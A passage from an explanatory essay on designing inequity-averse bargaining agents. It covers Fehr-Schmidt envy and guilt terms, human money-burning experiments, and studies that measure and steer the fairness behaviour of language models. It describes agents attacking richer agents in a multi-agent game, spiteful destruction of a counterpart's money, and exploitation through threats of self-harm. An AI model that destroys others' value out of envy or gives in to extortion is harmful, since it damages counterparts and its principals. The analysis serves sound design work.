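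A second fairness method penalises an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the others' rewards departs from a target. This method led to attacks instead. Low-reward agents used a beam that takes the agent it hits out of the game for 25 steps, and they aimed it mainly at high-reward agents, because hurting a richer agent reduced the gap just as well as earning more.

Demir and colleagues made three changes. First, they rescaled each agent's running total between its lowest and highest values so far, so that 0.8 means the total is high compared with that agent's own past totals. Second, they let the weight on the fairness term differ between agents, for example by making it larger for agents whose actions affected others more. Third, they stopped showing agents everyone's totals. Instead, agents exchanged information with the agents in view and passed on older estimates of the rest.

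With all three changes, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own coins, and did so faster than under the original method. In Harvest, both kinds of agent harvested, and they attacked each other less. The changes also helped when the agents had equal rewards but different abilities, such as beams of different widths. Demir and colleagues tested the changes only together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

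The repaired term no longer aims at equal payoffs, since two agents at 0.8 of their own ranges count as equal even if one earns three times as much. It also gives agents new figures to misreport, such as their highest past total. A single early windfall makes an agent look deprived afterwards. An agent that once reached a total of 20 and now has 5 scores 0.25, while one whose highest total was 10 scores 0.5 with the same 5. The local version also relies on agents to pass on true figures, but a negotiating counterpart has an incentive to falsify them.

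### Whose payoff counts

An AI agent has a score, but the money usually goes to a person or a company. A designer has to decide whether the formula uses the agent's score or the money that person or company receives, and people who bargain with AI face the same question. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) studied this question in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* with 78 participants in Osaka, 26 in each of three conditions. Pairs had up to three rounds of alternating offers to divide 100 points. Participants faced another person, a GPT-5.4 agent whose points were worth nothing to anyone, or the same agent when its earnings might determine another participant's payment.

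| Counterpart | Average opening offer by people | Opening offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI, no human beneficiary | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI, possible human beneficiary | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI less than they offered other people, and their average offer did not change when a human might benefit from the AI's share. However, they accepted the AI's offers more often when a human might benefit. This was not a response to better offers, because the AI opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 cases.

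Inequity aversion over money does not explain these acceptance rates. If an AI's points are worthless, a person who accepts 40 is ahead of everybody, so inequity aversion gives them no reason to refuse. Yet people refused about as often as when they faced another person. When a human receives the AI's points, the inequality is real and should lead to more refusals, but people refused less often. They may have used refusals to punish the proposer, and refused less when doing so might take money from somebody else. The experimenters did not directly tell participants that the AI's points could go to another person, so participants had to infer this from the payment rule.

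Comparing agents' scores is risky because a counterpart's owner can take the profit through a rebate or a separate fee, which keeps the counterpart's score low. Comparing the owners' total wealth can make an agent give away too much. If its owner is 200 richer than the other side, an agent with strong guilt will give away an entire deal worth 100, and its owner will still be richer. Comparing what each owner gains from the deal, including rebates and fees, avoids both problems, but the agent has to be able to trace the money. The Osaka result also gives sellers a reason to claim that a person depends on their AI's earnings, whether or not that is true.

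## Threats, destruction of value and other ways to exploit the two penalties

An agent that measures every payoff correctly can still behave badly. When it is behind, it has a motive to destroy the counterpart's money, because that shrinks its envy penalty even if nobody gains. A counterpart can also profit by threatening to harm itself, since its losses increase the agent's guilt penalty even if they are self-inflicted.

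### Paying to destroy

Suppose an agent is behind and can pay 1 to destroy k of the counterpart's payoff. The agent loses 1, and the gap shrinks by k − 1, so its utility changes by

−1 + α(k − 1)

The change is positive if

k > 1 + 1/α

which is the (1+α)/α condition that Fehr and Schmidt gave in 1999. The agent stops once the two are level, because further destruction would put it ahead. In a larger group, the formula spreads the envy weight over n − 1 comparisons, and every unit the agent spends puts it further behind the people it did not target. An agent that is behind everybody therefore needs a k above (n − 1)(1 + 1/α).

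| Envy weight α | Cut-off for k, two parties | Cut-off for k, last of five parties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The fines in Cleanup and Harvest destroyed 50 units for each unit spent, so the agents trained with α = 5 were far above their cut-off.

The losses can be large. If k = 3, an agent with α = 1 that holds 30 while its counterpart holds 70 will spend 20 to destroy 60, which leaves each side with 10. The total falls from 100 to 20, but the agent's utility rises from −10 to 10. In the same position, an agent with α = 5 and k = 1.5 spends all 30 and leaves its counterpart with 25.

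Refusing an ultimatum offer is a case of the same behaviour, so the preference that protects an agent from low offers also makes it give up its own money to destroy another's. A responder that refuses a share s gives up s to destroy the proposer's 1 − s, so k is (1 − s)/s, and substituting this into the condition gives the familiar threshold α/(1 + 2α).

The power to destroy can also produce a fair result without being used. If the counterpart with 70 knows what the agent will do, it does better to hand over 20 and keep 50 than to be left with 10. Fehr and Schmidt explained cooperation in public goods experiments in a similar way. A single member who will contribute if others do, and who is envious enough to punish free riders, can get everyone to contribute in full. In a group of four, a lone enforcer with α = 1 needs a punishment that destroys more than 6 units of a free rider's payoff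 for each unit the enforcer spends.

Punishment works as a deterrent only if the counterpart can foresee it and act to avoid it. Otherwise it only destroys value. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, warn that an AI system that values frustrating others' preferences will see conflict as less bad, and so be more willing to risk it. The envy term has this effect on an agent that receives less than its counterpart. If the agent gets 30 and the counterpart 70, a conflict that halves both payoffs lowers a selfish agent's utility by 15, but raises the utility of an agent with α = 1 from −10 to −5.

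### How people behave when they can burn money

People destroy money even when there is no behaviour to punish. Dawes, Fowler and colleagues, in *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007), gave 120 students random incomes in groups of four and let them pay 1 to cut or raise another member's income by 3. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge. Over five rounds, 68 percent of participants cut somebody's income at least once, and 74 percent raised somebody's. People with above-average incomes were the targets of 71 percent of the cuts.

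Dawes and colleagues concluded that a model like Fehr and Schmidt's, which specifies whose income people will change, fits better than Bolton and Ockenfels's comparison with the group average. Fehr and Schmidt's model correctly predicts whose income people cut, but not who pays to cut it. For the poorest of four, the cut-off is 3(1 + 1/α), which is above 3 for any α, so the formula implies that the poorest member never burns money in this experiment. But the lowest earners spent 96 percent more on cutting incomes than the highest earners did. Their behaviour would make more sense if they compared themselves with one rich person at a time, because an α above 0.5 would then be enough for them to burn money.

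In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001), participants in groups of four won money by betting, and the two whose surnames came first in the alphabet got extra money. Everyone could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price that Zizzo and Oswald varied between 2 and 25 percent of the amount destroyed. Of the participants, 62.5 percent did so, and the average participant lost 48.7 percent of their earnings.

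The formula predicts that the share of people who burn others' money falls sharply as the price of burning rises. The poorest member needs an α above 0.43 to burn at a price of 10 percent, but above 3 at a price of 25 percent. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 population, 70 percent of people have an α above 0.43, and only 10 percent have one above 3. Zizzo and Oswald found no relation between the price and the share of people who burned, although the amount they burned fell by almost half at the highest price.

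Participants who had received no gift also burned gifts more heavily than betting winnings, but a utility over final payoffs cannot distinguish between the two. Some of the favoured participants burned other people's money because they expected to have their own burned. One, certain of being "fried" by the others, explained, "So I fried them first". But this fear does not explain all the burning. Results were broadly similar in an experiment in Zizzo (2000), *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, where only one randomly chosen person's decisions took effect, so participants had no reason to worry about what the others would do.

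### The levelling-down objection

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar problem. If inequality is bad in itself, then an event that makes the better-off poorer is an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, named this the levelling-down objection and thought it seriously damaged the view that inequality is bad in itself.

One reply to the levelling-down objection is that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down makes an outcome better in one way but always worse overall, because people lose well-being. Parfit (2012) answered that a moral theory should be right about which facts make an outcome better, as well as about which outcomes are better overall. Larry Temkin rejects the principle behind the objection, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Temkin's main counterexample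 is proportional justice, the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve. It seems wrong for the wicked to flourish while the good suffer, even if changing this would benefit nobody.

Neither reply helps a designer much. The claim that levelling down is never better overall is false for the Fehr-Schmidt utility. With α = 1, it ranks a payoff of 10 each above 30 for the agent and 70 for the counterpart. If an agent that is behind can destroy some of the counterpart's payoff without reducing its own, any α above zero makes it prefer to do so. Temkin's defence depends on what people deserve, which the formula does not measure.

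Parfit's alternative was the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. An agent could follow it by maximising the sum of the square roots of the two payoffs. Such an agent would propose equal splits and never destroy anything. It would also accept every offer, however small, because refusing takes money from both sides. Any agent whose utility always rises with each party's payoff would accept every offer too. A designer who wants the agent to refuse unfair offers must either give it a utility that sometimes favours levelling down or have it refuse strategically, to get better offers.

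### Threats of self-harm

Guilt gives a counterpart a different kind of leverage. Suppose an agent with weak guilt is ahead, and the counterpart threatens to destroy k of its own payoff unless the agent pays p. If the agent refuses and the counterpart carries out the threat, the gap grows by k, which costs the agent βk in utility. If the agent pays, it loses p, but the gap shrinks by 2p, so the net cost is p(1 − 2β). The most it will pay is therefore

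p = βk / (1 − 2β)

| Guilt weight β | Most the agent pays to avert a loss of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 20 |
| 0.45 | 45 |

An agent with β above 1/3 will pay more than the counterpart threatens to lose. At β = 0.331, Nunnari and Pozzi's average for humans, it will pay up to 98 percent of that loss.

The formula holds only if the agent is not behind after paying. A payment of 5 narrows the gap by 10, so the agent must start at least 10 ahead. Once the two sides are equal, each unit paid costs the agent 1 + 2α in utility instead of 1 − 2β. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and a lead of 4, the agent would pay at most 2.5 instead of 5 to avert a threat to burn 10.

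A counterpart can repeat the threat. Starting from 70/30, four payments of 5 bring an agent with β = 0.25 to an equal split, which it would never have proposed itself. Further threats then take it below half, because if the counterpart burned 10, the agent would be ahead again and incur the guilt penalty. The envy penalty limits these losses. The agent stops paying once it is behind by βk/(α + β), where k is the amount the counterpart threatens to burn. With k = 10, this limit is 2 at α = 1 and 10 with no envy penalty.

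Strong guilt removes most of this leverage, but not the problem. An agent with β = 0.6 and α = 1 has already equalised the payoffs, and pays at most 1.7 to stop the counterpart from destroying 10 of its own payoff. But if the counterpart does destroy the 10, the agent hands over 5 to make the two sides equal again. The counterpart therefore loses only 5 instead of 10 by carrying out the threat.

A counterpart that cares only about money has no reason to carry out a threat to destroy money once the agent has refused, so an agent that reasons this through will pay nothing. The threat becomes credible if the counterpart has committed to it in advance, for instance through a contract that executes automatically, or if it bargains with many similar agents and wants a reputation for carrying out threats. An agent that learns by trial and error may also start paying without checking the counterpart's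 incentives, because its utility fell after earlier refusals.

Envy is much harder to exploit in this way. A counterpart that is ahead could demand payment for not earning a further k, and the agent would pay up to αk/(1 + 2α). This is always less than half of k, so a counterpart that could earn k would do better to earn it, and the demand is profitable only if the counterpart is bluffing.

### Refusing at random

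A fixed acceptance threshold is another weakness, because a proposer that knows the threshold will offer no more. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one.

In Yudkowsky's example, each side gets 12 from the fair outcome and 8 if cooperation fails. The agent should refuse a bargain that gives it 9 and the counterpart 14, because accepting would reward the counterpart for demanding more. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the counterpart, since the counterpart would have got 12 by being fair.

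When a sum cannot shrink in this way, refusing at random can have the same effect. Yudkowsky later described such a rule in a work of fiction, and *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extended it to threats. If the fair split is equal and the proposer demands a share d above one half, the responder accepts with probability just below 0.5/d. A demand for 60 percent succeeds slightly less than five times in six, so the proposer averages slightly less than half the sum.

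| Proposer's demand | Highest acceptance rate | Responder's average share | Response at α = 1 with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83.3% | 33.3% | Accepts 40% |
| 70% | 71.4% | 21.4% | Refuses |
| 80% | 62.5% | 12.5% | Refuses |
| 90% | 55.6% | 5.6% | Refuses |

A selfish proposer that knows the rule offers half, and no deals fail. A fixed threshold of one half would give the same incentive, but would lose every deal with a proposer that demanded more out of ignorance or stubbornness. The random rule saves most of the deals where the demand is only slightly too high. It also accepts low offers more often than a simpler rule suggested in a comment on Samin's post, which is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered. Under that rule, an offer of 40 percent would succeed only 40 percent of the time.

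The designer has to build the rule into the agent's policy, because a responder with α = 1 that only maximises its utility will accept a 60/40 offer once the proposer has made it.

The proposer must also believe that the agent will follow the rule. The proposer can learn little about a probability from one refusal, so the agent would need a public record of past decisions or a random draw that both sides can check. A comment on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, another post about the rule, adds that overoptimistic proposers may make low offers, hoping to get lucky.

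More deals fail when the parties sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose each believes it deserves 60 percent. The proposer demands 60 percent, but the responder thinks the proposer's fair share is 40 and accepts only two times in three, so a third of deals fail. Fehr-Schmidt agents with α = 1 and the same beliefs would each accept 40 percent, so they could always reach a deal. If each believes it deserves 80 percent, the Fehr-Schmidt agents never agree, while a quarter of deals still succeed under the random rule.

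In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested wasting less by giving each side what the other considers its fair share. If two parties each claim 60 out of 100, each gets 40 and 20 is wasted, compared with an average loss of 33 under random refusal. But a party's claim affects only the other side's payoff, so the party loses nothing by claiming too much. Other commenters objected that it could therefore use an exaggerated claim as a threat.

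An agent might adjust its standard of fairness when deals keep failing, to reduce its losses. A counterpart could then shift that standard by repeating the same unfair demand. But an agent that never adjusts keeps losing deals with parties that honestly disagree about what is fair. Nobody in these discussions offers a rule for telling honest disagreement from an attempt to shift the agent's standard.

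Repeated offers create another loophole. A proposer can demand 90 percent, which succeeds about five times in nine, and offer an equal split if the agent refuses, which gets it 72 percent on average. Samin's answer was to refuse all opening offers, explain the rule, and randomise only the response to the final one. This closes the loophole, but the agent has to know which offer is final, and it may miss a better offer that the counterpart makes for honest reasons, such as finding that its own alternatives are worse than it thought.

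The hardest objection concerns who commits first. If a proposer has irrevocably committed to demanding 60 percent, the responder would get 40 percent by always accepting, but averages only 33 percent under the rule. Refusing makes sense only if it influences what this proposer or others commit to. Samin argued that an agent should respond to the demand and ignore the commitment, so that a proposer gains nothing by committing. A commenter on the post replied that a proposer can reason the same way and ignore the responder's policy to encourage concessions, so the argument does not show which side should give way.

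The same rule can limit a counterpart's threats to harm itself. A counterpart that demands 5 and burns 10 of its own if refused loses on average when the agent pays less than two thirds of the time. But any chance of payment makes a bluff profitable on average, because the counterpart loses nothing when the agent refuses. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in encourages others to try extortion, while an ordinary successful bargain does not encourage anyone to do harm.

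### Repairing the penalties

The simplest fix is to cap the envy weight α. If the agent can destroy k units of the other side's payoff for each unit it spends, it has no reason to do so as long as α is at most 1/(k − 1). But lowering α also lowers the smallest share the agent will accept, which is 1/(k + 1) at the cap.

| Destruction per unit spent | Highest safe α | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|
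| 2 | 1 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25.0% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 2.0% |

A cap on α is therefore useful only where destroying other people's money is expensive. With the fines from Cleanup and Harvest, the safe value of α would make a two-party bargainer accept as little as 2 percent. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI system they see as less spiteful, but expect the effect to be small because competitors often won't know how spiteful the system is. Where the designer controls the agent's options, it is better to keep α and remove the actions that destroy other people's money, while still letting the agent refuse a deal.

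A more precise repair would be to compare only what the agreement assigns to each side, ignoring anything that either side destroys afterwards. Burning the counterpart's money would then cost the agent 1 without reducing its envy. A counterpart that burned its own money would not increase the agent's guilt, so threatening to do so would gain it nothing. Refusal would still work as before, because without an agreement the formula assigns nothing to either side.

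This repair blocks both kinds of destruction, but the agent would no longer punish free riders in a public goods game, and it would ignore a counterpart's real misfortunes as well as its staged ones. To make the agent respond to accidents, the designer would have to let it count losses that the counterpart did not cause, and a counterpart could then disguise a deliberate loss as an accident. The repair also does not cover a counterpart's threat to destroy part of the sum before the parties agree on a division.

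The designer could instead make the penalties depend on intentions. The envy weight would apply only if the counterpart chose an unequal outcome when a fairer one was available, and the guilt weight only to inequality that the agent itself caused. The overview *Ultimatum Game* reports that people are far more likely to accept $2 out of $10 if they know that the proposer could not offer more. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) cites a similar contrast between two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's food after a theft, while capuchins did so whenever the partner had more, and an unmodified Fehr-Schmidt agent likewise disregards how the inequality arose.

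Making the penalties depend on intentions would stop the agent from destroying the money of somebody who was merely lucky, as participants did in the experiment by Dawes and colleagues. It would also make a counterpart's threats to harm itself worthless, since the agent would not have caused the loss. The agent could still destroy a great deal in response to a deliberate slight, so it would still need a limit on punishment. Macé and colleagues point out that justified punishment is hard to distinguish from spite, and that developers would need tests to tell them apart.

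A counterpart can also exploit an agent's leniency towards proposers that have no choice. It can send a representative with no authority to offer more than 20 percent, as companies do when they have customer service staff with limited authority handle complaints. The agent accepts because the representative has no fairer option. To prevent this, the agent has to find out who set the representative's limits and treat the low offer as that party's choice.

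## Language-model agents in bargaining games

Language models already negotiate prices and contracts, but most have no explicit utility function. Their offers come from training on human text and from later training to be helpful and polite. A designer who wants such a model to follow the Fehr-Schmidt formula needs to know how it bargains by default, how to change that, and whether the change persists under pressure to make a profit.

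### Offers and demands without a fairness term

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six language models on the ultimatum game with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They asked each model either how much to offer or what minimum share to accept. In the prompts, the model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other side was either a person or another AI. Nobody answered the offers. Araujo and Uhlig repeated each combination 50 times, with no memory between repetitions.

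| Model | Average offer | Average minimum demanded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came close to the selfish prediction, offering very little and accepting almost anything. Other answers resembled human play, with offers of 40 or 50 percent. More surprisingly, some models often gave away well over half.

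A Fehr-Schmidt responder always accepts an equal split, so a Fehr-Schmidt proposer would never offer more than half, even to avoid refusal. Yet many of the models' written explanations cited the risk of refusal. Mistral 7B advised a person with $10 to keep $1 and offer an AI $9, to make acceptance more likely. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training for helpfulness causes this generosity, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

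The averages also obscure large differences in a single model's behavior. When Llama 3.3 played for itself against another AI, it offered about 92 percent of $10. When it advised a person in the same position, it recommended offering 20 percent or less, depending on how one fits the data. Fixed weights on material payoffs cannot explain this difference, because the payoffs were the same in both cases.

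Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers gave up. They assumed that a person refuses any offer below 25 percent, and that an AI refuses any offer below the average minimum that the same model had demanded as a responder. The most profitable offer is then the lowest one the responder would accept. When the models played for themselves against another AI, GPT-5 mini earned 8 percent less than the best possible payoff, DeepSeek R1 28 percent less and Llama 3.3 96 percent less.

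Llama 3.3 lost money by being too generous, but other models did so by offering too little. GPT-5 mini's loss rose to 60 percent against a person, because its offers averaged about 17 percent and many fell below the 25 percent that a person was assumed to accept. DeepSeek R1 advised people to offer an AI about 10 percent, but its own minimum in the AI's place was between 13 and 27 percent, so by this measure its advice lost the whole sum every time. The measure also counts deliberate fairness as a loss. An agent with a strong guilt term always offers half, and against a person it would give up a third of the best possible payoff.

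Five of these models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. In the Osaka experiment by Fu and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 out of 100 in almost every game.

### Estimates of α and β

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) estimates inequity-aversion weights for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The model played 50 sessions of three games, with six sets of payoffs for each game. In the first, an ultimatum game, the proposer could choose only between an equal split and one unequal split. The other two were a trust game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player learns whether the first cooperated before choosing.

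Lu and colleagues then searched for the weights that made the observed choices most likely, assuming that the model usually picks the option with the higher utility but sometimes errs. They compared these weights with estimates from 112 people who had played the same games.

| | Envy weight α | Guilt weight β |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.035 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Taken literally, these numbers mean that GPT-4o has a high guilt weight and an envy weight near zero. It would propose equal splits but accept as little as 3.3 percent, so a selfish proposer that knew those weights could take nearly everything.

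GPT-4o's choices do not support such a precise prediction. As a proposer, it did choose the equal split in 96 percent of cases. As a responder, it accepted 96 percent of 80/20 offers but only 54 percent of 85/15 offers. Refusal left each side with 10 in this version, so a responder with α = 0.07 is indifferent between accepting and refusing an 85/15 offer. People accepted 81 percent of 85/15 offers, even though their fitted α is higher than GPT-4o's. A single pair of weights has to fit all three games, so it can misrepresent behavior in any one of them.

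The high β is also consistent with behaviour that doesn't maximise any utility function. In the prisoner's dilemma with the strongest temptation to defect, a second player that returned cooperation got 45, as did the first player. If it defected, it got 90 and the first player got 10. The Fehr-Schmidt utility of defecting is then 90 − 80β, which is less than 45 if β is above 0.56. GPT-4o returned cooperation 90 percent of the time in this game and at least 98 percent of the time with the other five sets of payoffs.

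An agent with any β above 0.56 would cooperate with all six sets of payoffs, and so would an agent with a fixed rule of cooperating with anybody who cooperates. A different set of payoffs could separate the two explanations. If cooperation gave each player only 20, an agent with β = 0.61 would defect, because it values the 90/10 outcome at 41, while an agent following the fixed rule would still cooperate. Lu and colleagues describe the weights as a summary of behaviour, not a measurement of the model's internal preferences.

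Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, also found more guilt than envy. They estimated α at 0.45 and β at 0.54 for Gemma-7B, a small Google model that played the ultimatum game 100 times at each of several stakes from $2 to $10. However, both estimates may be artifacts of the method.

Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer, as a selfish responder would. But offers had to be in whole dollars, so the smallest positive offer was $1. With $1 as the acceptance threshold, the Fehr-Schmidt formula gives α = 0.125 for a sum of $10 and α = 0.5 for a sum of $4. An α estimate of 0.45 is therefore compatible with no envy.

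The β estimate of 0.54 for Gemma-7B appears to come from a formula that *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) had applied to older models. The formula sets β to one minus the share offered, and Gemma-7B offered about 46 percent. A proposer that gives away more therefore gets a lower guilt parameter. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 62 percent and gets a β of 0.38, while GPT-4 offered 46 percent and gets 0.54.

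Ross and colleagues took the formula β = 1 − x from Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, who had used it for a different choice. Participants in that study could either keep a whole sum, leaving the other person with nothing, or accept an equal payment to both. If the sum is 1 and somebody is indifferent between keeping it and a payment of x to each person, then 1 − β = x, which gives the formula. An offer in the ultimatum game does not reveal this x, and a selfish proposer may offer nearly half just to avoid refusal. The evidence that language models have a higher guilt parameter (β) than envy parameter (α) therefore rests mainly on Lu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o.

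Changing the stakes tests the Fehr-Schmidt formula, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 also multiplies the utility by 1,000 and should leave the acceptance threshold at the same share. But according to Araujo and Uhlig's fitted trend, DeepSeek R1's threshold was about 24 percent of $10 and only 4 percent of $10,000. To fit both thresholds, α would have to fall from 0.45 to 0.04.

The prompt matters too. Llama 3.3 demanded 10 percent on average in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, but Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, found that the same model accepted offers only above about 30 percent. These thresholds correspond to α = 0.12 and α = 0.75. Training differences can matter even more. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, behaved almost entirely selfishly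 in their three games. A designer who measures a model's inequity-aversion weights in one setting should not expect them to hold in another.

### Asking a model to be fair

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to describe the desired attitude in its instructions. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them divide $10. If the responder refused, the proposer could make another offer, for up to five rounds. The study covered 2,700 games with six models and combined every pair of attitudes with five ways of prompting the models to reason.

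When both sides were told to be fair, every game ended in a deal, almost always in the first round and with an equal split. The models also tended to choose strategies that matched their instructions. Proposers told to be fair opened with what they labelled a fair offer in 848 of 900 games, and those told to be greedy opened with a greedy offer in 896 of 899.

The word "fair" does not specify whether a responder should accept 40 percent, or whether it should refuse 60 percent because that is unfair to the other side. In a later check with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, as few as 30 percent of games ended in a deal when a selfless proposer faced a fair responder. A Fehr-Schmidt responder, by contrast, never refuses an offer for being too generous.

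Lu and colleagues got weaker results from instructions. Their instructions described GPT-4o as either purely self-interested or balancing self-interest with Kantian morality, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Cooperation stayed high under both descriptions and changed little with the payoffs. They did not give the model a formula or any weights, so their test does not show how well it would follow a precise mathematical objective.

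Ordinary code can calculate the Fehr-Schmidt utility of each offer and decide whether to accept it, while the language model only writes the messages. In Shea and Yu's car-selling agent, a separate network likewise chose the offers. If code makes the decision, the acceptance threshold cannot shift with the wording of the prompt. But the code still needs the payoffs as input, and a counterpart can misreport them in conversation.

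### Training on examples

A designer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. Lu and colleagues did this with 400 examples for each of two target utilities. One was pure self-interest, and the other gave equal weight to self-interest and Kantian morality.

Each training example contained a sequential prisoner's dilemma with new payoffs, the calculation, and the best choice under the target utility. The calculation assumed that other players cooperate as often as people had in the earlier experiment. For 80 percent of the examples, Lu and colleagues picked payoffs for which an altruistic or inequity-averse agent would choose differently from one with the target utility. The training therefore partly taught the model not to act like a Fehr-Schmidt agent.

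In the prisoner's dilemma, the self-interested version's rate of returning cooperation fell from 98 percent to zero. It still always cooperated when it moved first, even though its stated expectations about the other player made this the worse choice. Lu and colleagues suggest that the examples contained too many cases where cooperating first was the right answer.

The training, which used a different game, did not carry over well to bargaining. Before the training, GPT-4o accepted about half of the 85/15 offers. The self-interested version refused all of them, although accepting paid it 15 and refusing paid only 10, so the training had made it less self-interested in this game. The moral version accepted 2 percent of the offers.

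The same procedure could produce examples for any chosen α and β. Each example could contain an offer, the calculation of the responder's utility from it, and then the choice to accept or refuse. The poor transfer from the prisoner's dilemma suggests that the examples should include bargaining, with different stakes and different payoffs after a refusal. Otherwise the model may learn a habit from the training game instead of learning the calculation.

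Fine-tuning had no serious side effects in these tests. It left GPT-4o's accuracy on factual questions about the same and made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

### Steering internal activations

Fan and colleagues changed Llama 3.3's behaviour without retraining it, by altering its activations while it decided whether to accept offers of a share of 100 tokens. Activations are the numbers that each layer produces and the next layer uses as the model processes text.

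One method starts by recording the model's activations as it accepts some offers and refuses others. A simple classifier, called a probe, is then trained to predict the decision from these activations. The probe identifies a direction in the activations that separates acceptance from refusal, and adding more or less of that direction makes acceptance more or less likely. This method was compared with an instruction to be altruistic, and with prompts containing six worked examples, with the share of acceptances varied across prompts.

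| Method | Offers accepted from about | α with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30 | 0.75 |
| Instruction to be altruistic | 10 | 0.13 |
| Six worked examples in the prompt | 10 to 40 | 0.13 to 2 |
| Steering with the probe | 30 to 60 | 0.75 or more, but no α gives a threshold of 50 or above |

Fan and colleagues use "altruism" to mean accepting low offers, so their altruistic instruction made the responder easier to exploit. A designer who wants to protect the agent has to make it less willing to accept low offers. But a threshold set too high, such as 60, makes the responder refuse even an equal split.

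Steering allows finer adjustment than verbal instructions. In a separate test with lotteries, telling the model to be "barely" risk-seeking had no effect, while "slightly" produced extreme risk-taking. Changing the steering strength moved its choices more gradually. Steering had a smaller advantage in the ultimatum game because worked examples in the prompt also shifted the threshold gradually.

The direction the probe found may have nothing to do with fairness. Fan and colleagues trained the probe on the decisions themselves, so the direction may make the model more likely to accept whatever the other side receives. A Fehr-Schmidt responder's decision depends on both payoffs. With α = 1, it refuses 30 if the proposer gets 70, but accepts 30 if the proposer also gets 30. In these tests the two payoffs always added to 100, so the results cannot separate a dislike of inequality from a dislike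 of small amounts.

Fan and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of interpretable features. Boosting a feature labelled as altruism made it the most active one while the model decided. With the autoencoder, a designer can see which concepts are active as well as change the model's behaviour. But related features overlap, so boosting one can activate others, and strong steering can produce nonsense. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models usually do not provide.

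### Greedy counterparts

A fairness instruction is useful only if it still works against a counterpart that tries to get more than half. In the multi-round game that Yadav and colleagues used, delay carried no penalty and only the proposer made offers, so in theory the extra rounds don't change the outcome. A selfish proposer facing a responder known to have α = 1 keeps two thirds, as it would with a single offer.

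The fair responders did at least that well when both sides used GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Greedy proposers kept between 51 and 66 percent on average, depending on the model and the way of reasoning. Every game ended in a deal, usually after three or four rounds because the responders refused the early offers.

With other models, this resistance led to failed deals. Greedy proposers and fair responders using o3-mini failed to agree in four out of ten games with one reasoning method, and those using DeepSeek R1 failed just as often with a different method.

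Telling a responder to be greedy could protect it less well than telling it to be fair. DeepSeek R1 responders told to be greedy usually accepted an offer in the first or second round and got 12 to 29 percent of the money. Those told to be fair got about 36 to 43 percent in the games that ended in a deal. One possible reason is that "greedy" can mean either taking any money on offer, as a selfish responder would, or holding out for more. The Fehr-Schmidt formula avoids this ambiguity because α specifies exactly when to refuse.

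Yadav and colleagues expected greedy proposers to keep at least 70 percent, but the proposers settled for 60 to 64 percent on average. The team suspects that training for cooperation prevents models from being fully greedy. The final shares are weak evidence for this, because even a fully greedy proposer has a good reason to concede when its offers keep being rejected.

A check on newer models, with ten games per condition, suggests that the responder's attitude is one influence on how much the proposer keeps. As a greedy proposer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 kept 89 to 90 percent against selfless responders but only half against fair or greedy ones. GPT-5.2 kept 47 to 48 percent when both sides were greedy.

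### Bargaining for profit over several turns

Language models can also give away too much when the rules reward only their own profit. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a three-player trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everybody, and the other colours had private values that differed between players. The players took turns proposing trades, for nine turns in all, and each player's score was the increase in the value of its own chips.

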